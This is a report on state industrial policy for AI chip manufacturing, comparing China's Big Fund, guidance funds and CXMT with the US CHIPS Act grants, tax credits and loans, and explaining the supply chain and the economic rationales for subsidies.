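# State industrial policy and the manufacture of AI hardware: subsidies, tax credits and state finance in China and the West

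## AI hardware and the ways governments pay for factories

Industrial policy for AI hardware uses public money and rules to bring the manufacture of AI chips, memory and servers within a country's borders. China, the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all practise it. China uses state banks, plans, purchasing rules and state funds, such as the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund". The others mostly pay part of the cost of factories that private companies want to build, as the United States has done under the CHIPS Act of 2022.

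The main products in this report are AI accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's GPUs and Huawei's Ascend that are used to train and run AI models. No country makes a top-end accelerator alone. What a subsidy can buy depends a good deal on which stage of production it pays for, so this section describes production before funding.

### From a design to a server

Nvidia designs the B300 chip, which sells for roughly $40,000, but other companies manufacture it. Nvidia's engineers lay out the circuits with specialised design software and license some ready-made blocks of circuitry. The United States has 51% of world chip design and 68% of design software and licensed circuitry, according to Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated, exposing bottlenecks* (2025), a trade-press summary of industry figures. *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026), a survey by Taiwan's representative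 in Singapore, puts the American share of design higher, at about 69% in 2024.

The design then goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. In the foundry's factory, or fab, one machine lays a thin film on a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon. Another projects the circuit pattern through a mask onto a light-sensitive coating (lithography). Plasma or chemicals remove whatever the coating leaves exposed (etching), and an implanter fires atoms into the silicon to change how well it conducts. The fab also connects the transistors with copper wiring, polishing each layer flat before adding the next. Finally, it tests each die (a separate rectangle of circuitry on the wafer), and the share that work is called the yield.

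Lithography is the step whose equipment is hardest to buy. A fab needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines for processes of 5 nanometres and below, according to the OECD's *The chip landscape*. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds them. The nanometre figures are now more names for process generations than measurements, and a smaller number means denser transistors. American firms have 47% of the wider market for chipmaking equipment, according to Evertiq. EconPol's *Mutual Dependencies in the Global Semiconductor Value Chain*, a study of trade data, found that nine countries, including Germany and Japan, dominate trade in equipment and materials.

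Taiwan's TSMC is nearly always the foundry for leading-edge chips, which are made on the newest and densest processes. It took 72.3% of world foundry revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to market data that Tung reports. Samsung took 6.5%, and SMIC, China's largest foundry, took 5.1%. These shares include each company's revenue from fabs in all countries and from both old and new processes. The OECD instead measured capacity by location. In September 2025 Taiwan had capacity for 1.55 million wafers a month of advanced logic (chips that compute, on processes below 20 nanometres), compared with 0.84 million in the United States and 0.39 million in China. The 20-nanometre cutoff includes many fabs that could not make a B300, so the count probably understates Taiwan's lead in accelerators. China had the most capacity for mature logic, which is made on older processes, at 4.23 million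 wafers a month.

A processor this fast would spend much of its time waiting for data if it relied on ordinary memory. The B300 therefore has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside the processor. Manufacturers make HBM by stacking dies of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. Three companies supply nearly all HBM. SK hynix of South Korea had 50% of the market in the second quarter of 2026 and Samsung had 33%, according to Counterpoint Research figures that SamMobile (2026) reported. The third is Micron, an American firm. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that memory made up 63% of what the big American designers spent on accelerator components at the end of 2025. The logic dies, which most people would think of as "the chip", made up 13 or 14%.

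Advanced packaging joins a processor's logic and memory chips. TSMC's method, CoWoS, places the B300's two logic dies and eight HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin slice of silicon with dense wiring, and mounts the assembly on a substrate. Sources disagree about when packaging capacity was short and whether it still is. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) dates the shortage to late 2024 and early 2025, after which TSMC expanded and memory became the tighter constraint. TrendForce analysts, in April 2026 findings relayed by Tung, think that CoWoS capacity has been short since 2023, that the shortage has spread to substrates and packaging materials, and that relief will start only in 2027.

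Server assembly comes last. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet test the packaged chips and build them into servers with circuit boards, power supplies, cabling and often liquid cooling. One of Nvidia's large systems puts 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors in a single rack. According to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report*, the company's supply chain is still mainly in Asia but is expanding into the United States and Latin America.

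These stages depend on AI demand to very different degrees. In 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM by value, but only about 11% of its leading-edge logic wafers. Other leading-edge wafers went into products such as phones, PCs and network equipment. Epoch AI expects the AI share of logic to rise, but for now a new leading-edge fab adds to the supply of accelerators only if its owner wins orders from an accelerator designer and there is enough memory and packaging to match the wafers.

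### Depth and density

Supply-chain depth is the number of successive stages of production, from materials and equipment to finished servers, that a country can carry out itself. Supply-chain density is the number of capable suppliers at each stage that operate close to one another.

Taiwan's chip industry packs many large firms into a small area but relies on other countries for important inputs. The island is about 400 kilometres long and has four of the world's ten largest foundries and four of the ten largest contract packaging and testing firms. The EUV machines come from the Netherlands, the design software is mostly American, and two Korean companies make most of the HBM that TSMC's packaging lines use.

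The United States, by contrast, has much of the technology but can still lack the workers to install it. American companies design accelerators, write the design software, make HBM and build a large part of the world's chipmaking equipment, including etching machines, and there are leading-edge fabs on American soil. *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of the US Congress, reports that TSMC could not find enough people who knew how to install the machines in its first fab in Phoenix, Arizona. In July 2023 the company therefore delayed the start of mass production there from 2024 to 2025.

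Depth can also mean the ability to make each part, which a country may have well before it can make those parts in volume. Chinese firms can now design an accelerator, fabricate its logic and make HBM for it. But of the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026, only about 240,000 would use Chinese-made HBM. Half of the total would use a slower kind of memory, and most of the rest would use stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM.

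Spare capacity at one kind of fab also does little to replace capacity at another. The OECD found that 96% of the fabs able to make advanced logic make nothing else, and that a plant set up for power or analog chips cannot switch to advanced logic or memory. A country's total wafer output is therefore a poor guide to whether it could build an accelerator.

### How each instrument works

A grant is money the firm does not repay. Taxpayers bear the cost when the treasury pays, and the contract sets the payment schedule. Under the CHIPS Act, the US Commerce Department reimburses a company for money it has already spent as it completes agreed milestones, so the company must finance the work leading up to each one.

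An investment tax credit cuts a firm's tax bill by a fixed share of what it spends on a plant, currently 35% in the United States. Taxpayers bear this cost too, as lost revenue, but no official has to pick the project. Unless the law sets a cap, the cost grows with whatever qualifying firms choose to spend. The firm gets the benefit after it has spent the money and filed its return. A company with no profits may get nothing, since many tax breaks help only firms that owe tax, as the OECD points out in its work on industrial subsidies. A government can avoid this problem by paying cash instead of the credit.

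Below-market borrowing means taking a loan at a lower rate than a commercial lender would charge for the same risk. The borrower saves money on each interest payment, and the lender bears the cost. If the lender is a state bank, the public ultimately bears it, though the only visible sign may be a lower profit at the bank. The OECD found that Chinese industrial firms get an especially large part of their support this way, because state and policy banks issue most corporate loans in China at rates close to the official benchmark. Cheap loans suit steel and cement producers better than chipmakers, which rely more on selling shares than on debt. This is one reason governments have invested equity in chipmakers.

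With a loan guarantee, the government promises to repay a private lender if the firm cannot. This reduces the lender's risk, so the lender charges the firm less interest from the start. Taxpayers pay nothing unless the firm defaults. They then owe the guaranteed part of the loan, possibly years after the officials who signed the guarantee have left their posts.

State equity means that the government, or a fund it controls, buys shares in a firm. The firm gets capital at once, with no interest to pay and no date for repayment. The purchase includes a subsidy if the state pays more than the shares are worth or is willing to accept poor returns indefinitely. The size of that subsidy is hard for outsiders to estimate, and the OECD's subsidy database does not yet count equity.

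Cheap land and power usually come from local governments and utilities. A company gets discounted land before construction starts, and the city gives up sale proceeds. The company then gets cheap electricity month by month once the fab is running, at the expense of the utility's owners or its other customers. These subsidies are easy to miss. Governments are supposed to report their subsidies to the World Trade Organization, but the OECD notes that some of those reports have left out support from local and regional authorities.

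Purchasing rules and tariffs shift the cost of supporting factories onto customers. A purchasing rule requires or pressures buyers to choose domestic products, which leaves them with higher prices or worse performance. Nvidia reports that the Chinese government has encouraged customers to buy from Nvidia's China-based competitors and discouraged them from buying Nvidia's data-centre chips. A tariff is a tax on imports that importers pay and pass on where they can. It raises revenue for the treasury and lets domestic producers charge more or sell more. President Trump argued in March 2025 that tariffs give companies a stronger reason to build American fabs than CHIPS Act awards do. Tariffs certainly cost the treasury less. But a fab takes years to build, and neither a tariff nor a purchasing rule gives a firm any cash until it has chips to sell. At most, the promise of a protected market makes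 it easier to raise money in the meantime. A tariff that also covers chipmaking equipment would make the fab itself more expensive.

### An invented fab costing $20 billion

Suppose a company plans a $20 billion fab and gets four kinds of help. The market interest rate is 6%, and all the figures are invented.

| Support | Money that changes hands | Value as a subsidy | When the firm benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
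| 35% tax credit on the full cost | $7 billion | $7 billion | After it has spent the money and filed |
| Grant | $1 billion | $1 billion | As it completes milestones |
| $5 billion loan at 4%, principal due after ten years | $5 billion, which the firm repays | $100 million a year | With each interest payment |
| Sale of shares to the state at a fair price | $2 billion | Nothing | At the sale, as capital |

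The loan saves the firm two percentage points of interest on $5 billion, or $100 million a year. Ten such payments come to $1 billion, but later money is worth less than money now, and at a 6% discount rate the payments are worth about $740 million on the day the firm borrows. This makes the whole package a subsidy of about $8.7 billion, or 44% of the cost of the fab. Simply adding up the sums in the second column would give $15 billion of state support for the same factory. Much of the disagreement over who subsidises more comes from such choices about how to count support.

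Timing matters nearly as much. If the credit arrives three years after the spending, its $7 billion is worth about $5.9 billion when the company needs it, and the company has to find the $7 billion elsewhere while it builds. The shares contain no subsidy, but they provide $2 billion that the company does not have to raise from private investors. For a company that private investors will not invest in, that could decide whether the fab is built.

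The terms can change any of these numbers. If the state pays $2 billion for shares worth $1.5 billion, the extra $500 million is a subsidy. If it guarantees a commercial loan and the lender cuts its rate by two percentage points, the firm saves the same $100 million a year, less any fee, even though the government lends it nothing.

### Why governments step in

The oldest economic argument for subsidies is learning by doing, the fall in cost and defects as a producer's accumulated output grows. In chipmaking this works largely through yield, the share of dies that work. In a simple model where defects land at random, yield is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre (an invented figure), a large accelerator die of 8 square centimetres yields 45%. Halving the defect density raises the yield to 67%,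 which cuts the cost of each working die by a third. A new fab starts with low yields and has to compete with rivals that raised theirs years ago. That alone does not justify a subsidy, since private investors often fund early losses they expect to recover. It must also be true either that know-how leaks to other firms through suppliers and departing engineers, so that the pioneer cannot earn the return on it, or that lenders are too short-sighted or too badly informed to wait. A later section examines the evidence on how fast chipmakers learn and how much of their know-how leaks.

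The second argument for state support is coordination. A maker of specialty gases will not build beside a fab that may never open, the fab's owner hesitates to come to a region with no gas supplier, and chip designers do not want to rely on a foundry with no record. Each would commit if the others did, so a government can get them started by paying several of them at once or by promising to buy the output. Private firms can do this too. According to Epoch AI, large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK hynix, including the EUV machines. That case involves a few very rich buyers and one supplier they all know. The argument for state support looks stronger where suppliers are small and numerous and none could pay for the rest.

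National security is the reason legislators give most readily for subsidizing fabs, and it applies even if the fab never makes money. A company that buys all its chips from Taiwan saves money every year, but a blockade would also hurt armies and hospitals that had no say in that decision. Private buyers therefore spend less on securing their supply than the country as a whole would want. For this reason, the CHIPS Act told the Commerce Department to give priority to a secure supply of chips for national security and critical infrastructure. Chinese planners can point to supplies that Washington has already cut. American rules have restricted exports of Nvidia's best accelerators to China since 2022, and new controls cut off HBM at the end of 2024. In the last month before those controls, Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers. The weakness of the security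 argument is that it can justify almost any fab at almost any price. It also leaves open whether a plant in a friendly country would provide most of the same security for less money.

### Ends of a range

Industrial policies can be compared by who chooses what to build, who provides the capital, who bears the loss if a plant fails and who decides what customers may buy. These questions are more useful than the common labels "state-directed" for China and "market-based" for the United States, which describe tendencies. A government may largely leave companies to choose what to build yet tightly control what customers may buy, or do the reverse.

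The United States leaves the choice of product mostly to companies, but it negotiates milestones with them and decides which foreign customers Nvidia may serve. In August 2025 it also agreed to take a 9.9% stake in Intel in return for money it had largely awarded as grants. China uses a state fund, state banks and official pressure on buyers, but it also has many chipmakers. The OECD found that, of the nine economies with the most wafer capacity, China is the only one where the five largest companies hold less than half of that capacity. In South Korea, where most public support for industry comes as tax breaks, two private companies dominate chipmaking.

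## The case for state direction: China's system

Chinese planners and sympathetic economists argue that private investors will not fund the slow, risky stages of chipmaking, that foreign governments can cut off anything China buys abroad, and that only the state can get equipment makers, fabs and customers to commit to one another at the same time. The case for making the state investor, lender and customer at once depends on the claim about coordination, because a generous tax credit might be enough if the only problem were cautious investors, and China could stockpile if it were only foreign supply.

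### The argument

CXMT, China's leading maker of DRAM, is the usual example of investors' caution. When its founder, Zhu Yiming, decided to enter the business in 2016, private investors balked at the starting costs and at the lead of Samsung and SK hynix, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *“Hefei model” of state capital investment is boosting emerging industrial clusters*. Hefei, the capital of Anhui province, put up most of the money instead.

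The claim about foreign suppliers is the hardest to dispute. The United States began cutting off supplies well before it imposed controls on accelerators and HBM. In 2018 it banned sales of components to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, and it then restricted Huawei's access to chips. Later, it and its allies restricted China's access to chipmaking equipment. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, concludes that these shocks made China's long-standing goal of self-reliance urgent. Chinese officials now want "independent and controllable" technology in every strategic sector.

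The case for coordination starts from the standoff between suppliers and customers described earlier. A new Chinese toolmaker needs a working fab to improve its machines, but a fab has little reason to risk its wafers on them while it can still buy foreign machines. A state that owns part of both companies can push them to cooperate. After CXMT's share listing passed its review in May 2026, the Chinese researcher Dong Shaopeng credited "policy guidance, industrial efforts and coordinated support from the financial system", according to Global Times' *CXMT Corp passes IPO review, plans 2nd-largest fundraising after SMIC* (2026).

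The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, draws on all three claims. In its October 2025 recommendations for the plan, the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China (2025) called on the government to "adopt extraordinary measures, and promote decisive breakthroughs in key core technologies" (translated in Geopolitechs' *China's plan for the next five years (2026–2030)*). The recommendations list integrated circuits first, ahead of machine tools and basic software, and call for breakthroughs "across the full chain". The final plan, published in March 2026, keeps the phrase "extraordinary measures".

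Nobody outside the leadership seems to know what the “extraordinary measures” are. Trivium China's *Beijing vows “extraordinary measures” for tech self-sufficiency* (2025) said the meaning was unclear but predicted a much more aggressive push to replace foreign technology. For now, the phrase is mainly a signal to officials and bankers that chips take priority.

### Liu's theory of upstream subsidies

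The Princeton economist Ernest Liu (2019), in *Industrial Policies in Production Networks*, made the formal case that some subsidies for selected industries can correct existing waste, although most economists have held that such subsidies waste resources.

Liu models an economy as a network of sectors that buy inputs from one another. Frictions make these inputs more expensive. A firm may have to borrow to pay its supplier up front, for instance, so a dollar of inputs costs it more than a dollar. Firms therefore buy too few inputs. Their suppliers end up too small and buy too little from their own suppliers, and the shortfall grows at each step up the chain.

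The central measure is a sector's distortion centrality, ξ = μ/γ. Here μ is the sector's influence, the percentage by which the economy's total factor income (wages and the like) rises when the sector becomes 1% more productive, and γ is its Domar weight, the sector's sales divided by total factor income. Influence measures the benefit of helping a sector, and the Domar weight measures the cost, since a given rate of subsidy costs more in a bigger sector. Without frictions the two are equal, so ξ is 1 in every sector. Where ξ is above 1, the sector is too small, and a dollar of subsidy raises output by ξ − 1 dollars, net of its cost.

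Liu's slides on *Industrial Policies in Production Networks* use a chain from iron to machines to textiles. Chipmaking equipment, chips and servers can form the same kind of chain. Suppose that equipment makers use only labour, chipmakers rely equally on labour and equipment, and server makers rely equally on labour and chips. Suppose also that financing adds 10% to the price of every input.

| Sector | Influence (μ) | Domar weight (γ) | Distortion centrality (ξ) | Net effect of a $1 subsidy |
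|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 0.25 | 0.22 | 1.13 | +13 cents |
| Chips | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.03 | +3 cents |
| Servers | 1.00 | 1.07 | 0.93 | −7 cents |

The financing cost lowers the share of workers making equipment from 25% to 22% and raises the share making servers from 50% to 54%. Subsidising equipment moves workers back to where their work is worth more, while subsidising servers worsens the imbalance. Subsidising every sector in proportion to its value added has no effect, because ξ always averages 1. To a first approximation, the gain from a whole programme is the covariance between ξ and subsidy spending per unit of value added.

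Equipment scores highest here because of the frictions facing its makers' customers, and those customers' own customers, even though the makers face none themselves. The planners make a different argument, claiming that investors are too timid to fund upstream firms. On Liu's reasoning, the case for subsidising Chinese toolmakers is strong when fabs struggle to finance their purchases and weak when fabs can raise money easily, as CXMT could by summer 2026.

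Liu argues that officials in China hardly need to measure market frictions, which critics of industrial policy often say they cannot do. Chinese industry in 2007 was close to a simple chain, with upstream sectors selling mostly to other upstream sectors, so the ranking of sectors barely changed under different estimates of the frictions. Electronic components and specialised industrial equipment were in the top ten, along with iron, steel and basic chemicals. Tobacco came last. Private firms in the high-ranking sectors also paid lower interest rates and lower taxes, which suggests that the government had been favouring roughly the right sectors.

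Liu's benchmark estimate is that these policies raised China's output by 3.6%. The five estimates range from 2.0% to 6.7%, and the highest is the best known. Under the benchmark, output would have fallen by 1.4% if the government had favoured sectors by their sales instead.

None of this shows that the Big Fund was a good investment. The data are from years before it existed, and the sectors are too broad to help anyone choose between two makers of etching machines. The formula is an approximation that holds best for small subsidies, and the model leaves out the politics of who gets the money, as Liu acknowledged in *Optimising Production* (2019). "Upstream first" is not a general law of networks either. By 2024 Liu was presenting four papers on industrial policy in networks whose recommendations varied with the mechanism, according to Markus' Academy's *Industrial Policy* (2024).

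### From a priority to a factory

DiPippo and colleagues sort China's system into five channels with 18 instruments.

| Channel | Instruments |
|---|---|
| Fiscal | Direct subsidies; corporate tax breaks; support for science and R&D; government procurement; talent programmes |
| Financial | Government equity; credit support; capital markets |
| Real economy | Below-market inputs such as land and energy; industrial parks and special zones; trade and foreign-investment measures |
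| Party-state and firms | Advantages for state-owned firms; Party presence in firms and regulatory steering; mobilisation of private firms |
| Overseas | Belt and Road Initiative; overseas finance; industrial parks abroad; technical standards |

The Party's top leaders set priorities, and the ministries write the programmes. Under Xi Jinping, the leadership has placed Party commissions above the ministries, including commissions for finance and for science and technology created in 2023. Among the ministries, the National Development and Reform Commission leads on planning, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology draws up technology roadmaps. In one newer kind of programme, the state publishes a list of technology bottlenecks and gives flexible funding to teams that sign up to solve one by a deadline.

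Local governments carry out most of the industrial policy, providing land, building industrial parks and putting money into local funds. Local planning offices still answer mainly to their city or province, and officials win promotion largely through economic growth, so a mayor has good reason to want a chip plant whatever neighboring cities are building. Xi complained in 2025 that officials everywhere were proposing the same AI, computing and electric-car projects, and asked, "Should every province in the country be doing so?"

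Much of the equity comes through government guidance funds, which buy stakes in firms in priority industries. A government supplies the first capital and sets the priorities, and professional managers pick the firms, often alongside private investors. There were fewer than 100 such funds in 2014 and more than 2,100 by 2024. Their commitments had passed 13 trillion yuan by 2025, but they had invested only about half of that.

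State banks control far more money. In August 2025, Chinese companies had 183 trillion yuan in bank loans and 12 trillion yuan in equity financing. The central bank steers some of this lending by offering banks cheap funds for particular kinds of loan, such as a 500-billion-yuan facility in 2024 for technology and new equipment. But most manufacturers pay for investment out of profits and borrow mainly when they are in trouble or expanding fast. DiPippo and colleagues think credit works best for adding capacity and poorly for long, uncertain research.

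Tax relief is more predictable. Approved high-technology firms pay 15% corporate income tax instead of 25%, and chip companies can get tax holidays lasting several years. Firms may also deduct 200% of their R&D spending from taxable profit. A profitable firm that spends 100 yuan on research saves 50 yuan in tax at the 25% rate, compared with 25 yuan under an ordinary deduction.

Loss-making firms, which gain little from tax relief, can raise money on the stock market. Shanghai's STAR Market, which opened in 2019, accepts companies that have yet to make a profit, and the exchange screens applicants for "hard technology". Companies listed there had raised nearly 1.1 trillion yuan by August 2025. A listing gives the firm access to private savings and eventually lets the early state investors sell their stakes.

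The state's last step is to provide customers. Government bodies bought about 3.5 trillion yuan of goods and services in 2022, and state-owned firms bought about 38 trillion, so instructions to state firms matter far more than the government's own orders. Since 2025, domestic goods have also had a 20% price advantage in bids for government contracts. If officials apply it as a cut to the domestic bid, a Chinese server priced at 120,000 yuan is treated as costing 96,000 and beats a foreign one priced at 100,000.

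One chip company can collect support at nearly every one of these steps. DiPippo and colleagues find that coordination is strongest in setting goals and weakest in carrying them out, which counts against the planners' third claim or at least narrows it. Beijing can get every province to pursue semiconductors, but has found it much harder to stop them all from building the same thing.

### The Big Fund

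The Big Fund is the national guidance fund for chips. Its three phases raised 138.7 billion yuan in 2014, 204.1 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. *Semiconductors*, a survey by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, likewise gives the total as more than 686 billion. The finance ministry is the largest shareholder in the third phase. State banks and investment firms owned by the Shenzhen and Beijing governments also contributed, according to Gao's *Beijing answers Biden's CHIPS Act with the $47.5 billion Big Fund III* (2024).

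The first phase spread its money across 23 companies, including the foundries SMIC and Hua Hong, the packaging firm JCET, the toolmaker NAURA and the memory maker YMTC, according to TrendForce's *China’s Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026), which cites Chinese-language reports. The fund reported a 125% return on this phase over 2014–2019, which DiPippo and colleagues treat as an outlier among guidance funds.

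The second phase gave more weight to gaps in the supply chain as American restrictions tightened, but it still put fabs first. According to one report relayed by TrendForce, the second phase's largest investment was $1.5 billion in SMIC. That investment cannot have been the largest if the fund also put 14.6 billion yuan (about $2 billion) into a sister company of CXMT in 2023, as the Taipei Times (2023) reported from company records.

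The third phase has shifted from mature fabs to equipment and materials, advanced packaging and AI chips. It put 450 million yuan into Tuojing Jianke, which develops machines for stacking and bonding the dies in HBM. It has also bought 18% of a Hefei company that packages chips made of several dies, and has invested in designers of AI accelerators and of the switching chips that link computers.

This shift follows from the argument for state money, because fabs can increasingly raise capital from the public, while export controls have blocked imports of some equipment and made it scarce. Progress looks slow, though. By August 2026, the packaging arm had disclosed only two investments. One was for 300 million yuan, and together with the Tuojing Jianke deal it comes to about 0.2% of the fund's 344 billion yuan. Other deals may be larger or undisclosed, but the fund's total size is so far a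 poor guide to how much toolmakers have received.

### CXMT, from city money to the stock market

CXMT began in May 2016 as a joint project of a Hefei state investment fund and GigaDevice, Zhu's memory-design company, according to Caixin Global (2020). The city took 80% of the first phase of a planned 150-billion-yuan plant, which was the largest industrial project in Anhui at the time.

The company received more state money as it grew. In 2020 its parent raised 15.65 billion yuan from investors including the Big Fund, Hefei's state-asset agency and a provincial fund, as well as GigaDevice and a fund owned by the phone maker Xiaomi. The Business Standard's *China invests $5.4 billion in two-year-old memory chipmaker* reported that the sister company, Changxin Xinqiao, raised 39 billion yuan from government-backed investors in 2023. The Big Fund's 14.6 billion yuan was part of that round.

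Customers and private investors came later. CXMT's share of the world DRAM market rose from 4% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026). The company had planned to raise 29.5 billion yuan on the STAR Market, but Cheng's *China chipmaker CXMT jumps 466% after record-breaking Shanghai IPO* (2026) reports that it raised 57.9 billion. The shares sold at 8.66 yuan and opened at 49.50 on July 27, 2026. At that opening price, CXMT was worth 3.31 trillion yuan ($489 billion), more than any other company listed in mainland China, according to Howard Liu's *CXMT surges 472% on debut to become most valuable mainland China-listed firm* (2026). The securities regulator had held meetings to calm fears that the sale would drain money from other technology shares.

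The state has made a large paper gain on CXMT. The Big Fund's second phase directly holds about 8.73% of the company, a stake worth roughly 50 billion yuan at the issue price and 290 billion at the opening price. Both values would be about a tenth lower if the percentage dates from before the new shares were issued. At the opening price, the stake was worth more than the whole second phase had raised. However, the state has not yet sold, and CXMT received only the issue price for the new shares.

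Chinese state media have presented the listing as proof of the "Hefei model" (for example, Zhu, 2026, *CXMT's rise seen as success of 'Hefei Model'*, *China Daily*). The listing is good evidence that public money can keep a chipmaker going through years when private investors will not, but weaker evidence that officials choose better than investors do. Hefei was one of many cities making such bets, and the listing came during an AI-driven memory boom that no one in 2016 could have counted on. CXMT's part in AI is also still small. It has sold mostly ordinary memory for consumer electronics, and Chinese-made HBM remains scarce enough to limit Huawei's output of accelerators.

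### Design faults and Beijing's remedies

Many guidance funds don't provide capital for as long as the argument for them requires. DiPippo and colleagues report that funds typically run for six or seven years, while many hard-technology firms need 12 to 15. More than half of local funds also used contracts that required start-ups to buy back their shares if they missed a revenue or listing target, which made the equity more like a loan. In January 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, told funds to seek long-term investors and to stop judging managers on a single project or a single year. Managers who did proper due diligence can now avoid blame for losses. Shanghai has set up a 10-billion-yuan fund with a 15-year horizon.

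Duplication comes from rules that require local funds to invest in their own area. A poor province with no good chip company must either back a weak one or leave the money idle. The State Council has told provinces to merge funds and to check national capacity data before they invest. In January 2026, four central agencies issued rules that added national lists of what funds may and may not back, and in March the State Council announced a list of subsidies that local governments may no longer offer. These measures should reduce duplication, but they could also prevent investments like Hefei's in CXMT, which was expensive and risky enough that a cautious central planner might have rejected it.

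The selection of firms for political reasons is harder to fix. Firms gain by presenting themselves as strategic, sometimes even when their business is weak. Political pressure has also helped unqualified firms get large sums, as it did with Wuhan Hongxin, a chip venture that later collapsed. The 2026 rules require yearly evaluations of whether each fund has invested in the approved areas. These evaluations may keep money out of property and share speculation, but they reward political alignment more than before.

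In 2022 investigators accused senior managers of the Big Fund of steering billions of yuan to favoured firms and embezzling state money. Guidance funds now have to register, and those that do badly in an evaluation can receive warning letters or lose part of their management fees. Managers are thus supposed to take more risks under closer supervision, and it is not obvious that they can do both. DiPippo and colleagues think it is too early to tell whether the reforms have improved investment, and they doubt that oversight alone will fix faults in the funds' design.

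### From subsidies to mandates

Since about 2022, the central government has relied less on cash. Its property crackdown of 2020 led to a collapse in land sales, which had funded much of local governments' support for industry. Subsidies disclosed by listed non-financial companies fell from about 240 billion yuan in 2022 to 182 billion in 2025, and their tax breaks also fell.

China now uses mandates to do some of what it did through subsidies. For example, state firms must consider newly developed Chinese equipment on equal terms with established products. The manufacturer insures the equipment against faults, and the central government pays most of the premium. This gives a new toolmaker the first customer that advocates of coordination say it needs. But the buyer still bears the lost production if a machine performs badly, and subsidy figures don't include that loss. DiPippo and colleagues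 leave open whether the change makes the policy more efficient or amounts to "a proliferation of unfunded obligations".

The same approach extends to AI. Boullenois, Black and Caruso (2026), in *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy*, a Rhodium Group study for the US Chamber of Commerce, describe a shift towards creating demand, with public bodies and state-owned firms buying new technologies at scale. The government also gives consumers cash through a trade-in scheme, which now covers phones, tablets and some AI-enabled products. It set aside 250 billion yuan for the scheme in 2026.

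The trade-in money helps to sell devices but does little for accelerators in data centres. For accelerators, there is more evidence of officials pressing buyers than of officials paying them. Nvidia, for example, reports official encouragement to avoid its chips. In January 2026 the United States approved exports of Nvidia's H200 accelerator to China under strict conditions, so a Chinese cloud company that buys a slower domestic chip under official pressure is giving up a faster one that the United States would let it buy.

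## The case for subsidising private chipmakers: the United States

Supporters of the CHIPS Act believe that chipmakers know better than officials what to build, and that their shareholders should bear the loss if they choose badly. They think the government should pay only for the extra cost of building in the United States and for the security that the whole country gains from a domestic supply, because the market covers neither. The CHIPS Act had the American government contribute to projects that companies had proposed, whereas Chinese planners want the state to invest, lend and buy.

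Since 2025 the Trump administration has run the programme on different terms. It wants shares in return for grants, larger investment commitments for the same money, and tariffs on companies that do not build in the United States.

### The cost gap

The United States had about 37% of the world's chipmaking capacity in 1990 and about 10% in 2022, according to industry figures that the Congressional Research Service cites. Supporters of the Act attribute much of this decline to cost. Building a new fab costs about 30% less in Asia than in the United States, and about 50% less in China, according to *The Trump Administration Should Refrain From Taking Equity in Semiconductor Companies*, a comment from ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours the grants. ITIF also cites a study which found that owning and running a fab for ten years costs 25 to 50% more in the United States than elsewhere,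 and that foreign governments' incentives explain 40 to 70% of the gap.

If a fab costs $20 billion over ten years in Asia, on those figures the same fab would cost $25–30 billion in the United States. Foreign subsidies account for $2–7 billion of the difference, and the rest comes from other causes, such as higher construction costs. ITIF says that the grants "level the playing field", but that describes only the part that offsets foreign subsidies. A government that also pays for the rest is buying security, and the cost gap doesn't measure how much that security is worth.

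The Act's backers cared more about where fabs were built than about who owned them. Congress let foreign companies apply as long as they spent the money in the United States. Senator Cornyn, a Texas Republican, says in *Cornyn Hails CHIPS Successes, Texas Semiconductor Boom* (2026) that the goal was "to restore American leadership in the semiconductor manufacturing industry", and cites the fabs of Samsung, a Korean company, as a leading example.

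### From application to payment

Congress provided $39 billion for manufacturing incentives through fiscal year 2026 and another $11 billion for research. It later reserved $3.5 billion of the $39 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme to supply leading-edge chips to the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The Commerce Department could also use up to $6 billion to support as much as $75 billion in loans and guarantees. The $6 billion could support that much lending because the federal budget counts a loan at its expected cost to the government, which is far below its face value.

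The department opened applications for fabs in February 2023. A company had to propose a project and show that it could finance most of the cost. Officials gave most weight to economic and national security, and also judged whether the project had customers, sound finances, a workable construction plan and a plan for hiring. If they liked the proposal, the two sides signed preliminary terms, which did not guarantee any money. The department then carried out due diligence on the company's finances and plans, and negotiated a final award.

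Each final award sets milestones for construction, installing equipment and reaching a minimum level of production. The department pays after the company proves that it has met one. The Government Accountability Office (2026), in *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements*, describes three kinds of date in these contracts. A company that misses the anticipated completion date faces no penalty. If it misses the due date, it loses the payment for that milestone. If it misses the clawback date for the whole project, the government may demand back the money it has already paid.

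Companies applying for grants have a reason to forecast low profits, since a less profitable project appears to need more help. To discourage this, the department negotiated "upside-sharing" agreements for 27 of the first 40 projects, under which a company hands over part of any profit above a set threshold. According to GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, officials wanted the agreements to encourage honest forecasts and did not expect to collect much from them. The department has since removed the agreements from two projects and revised the agreement for another.

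By the end of January 2025, the Commerce Department had awarded 19 companies up to $30.7 billion for 40 projects and lent two of them $5.5 billion. About 59% of the award money was for leading-edge logic, 20% for leading-edge memory and 10% for current and mature chips. Companies picked their own products and processes, but officials decided which kinds of chip got most of the money.

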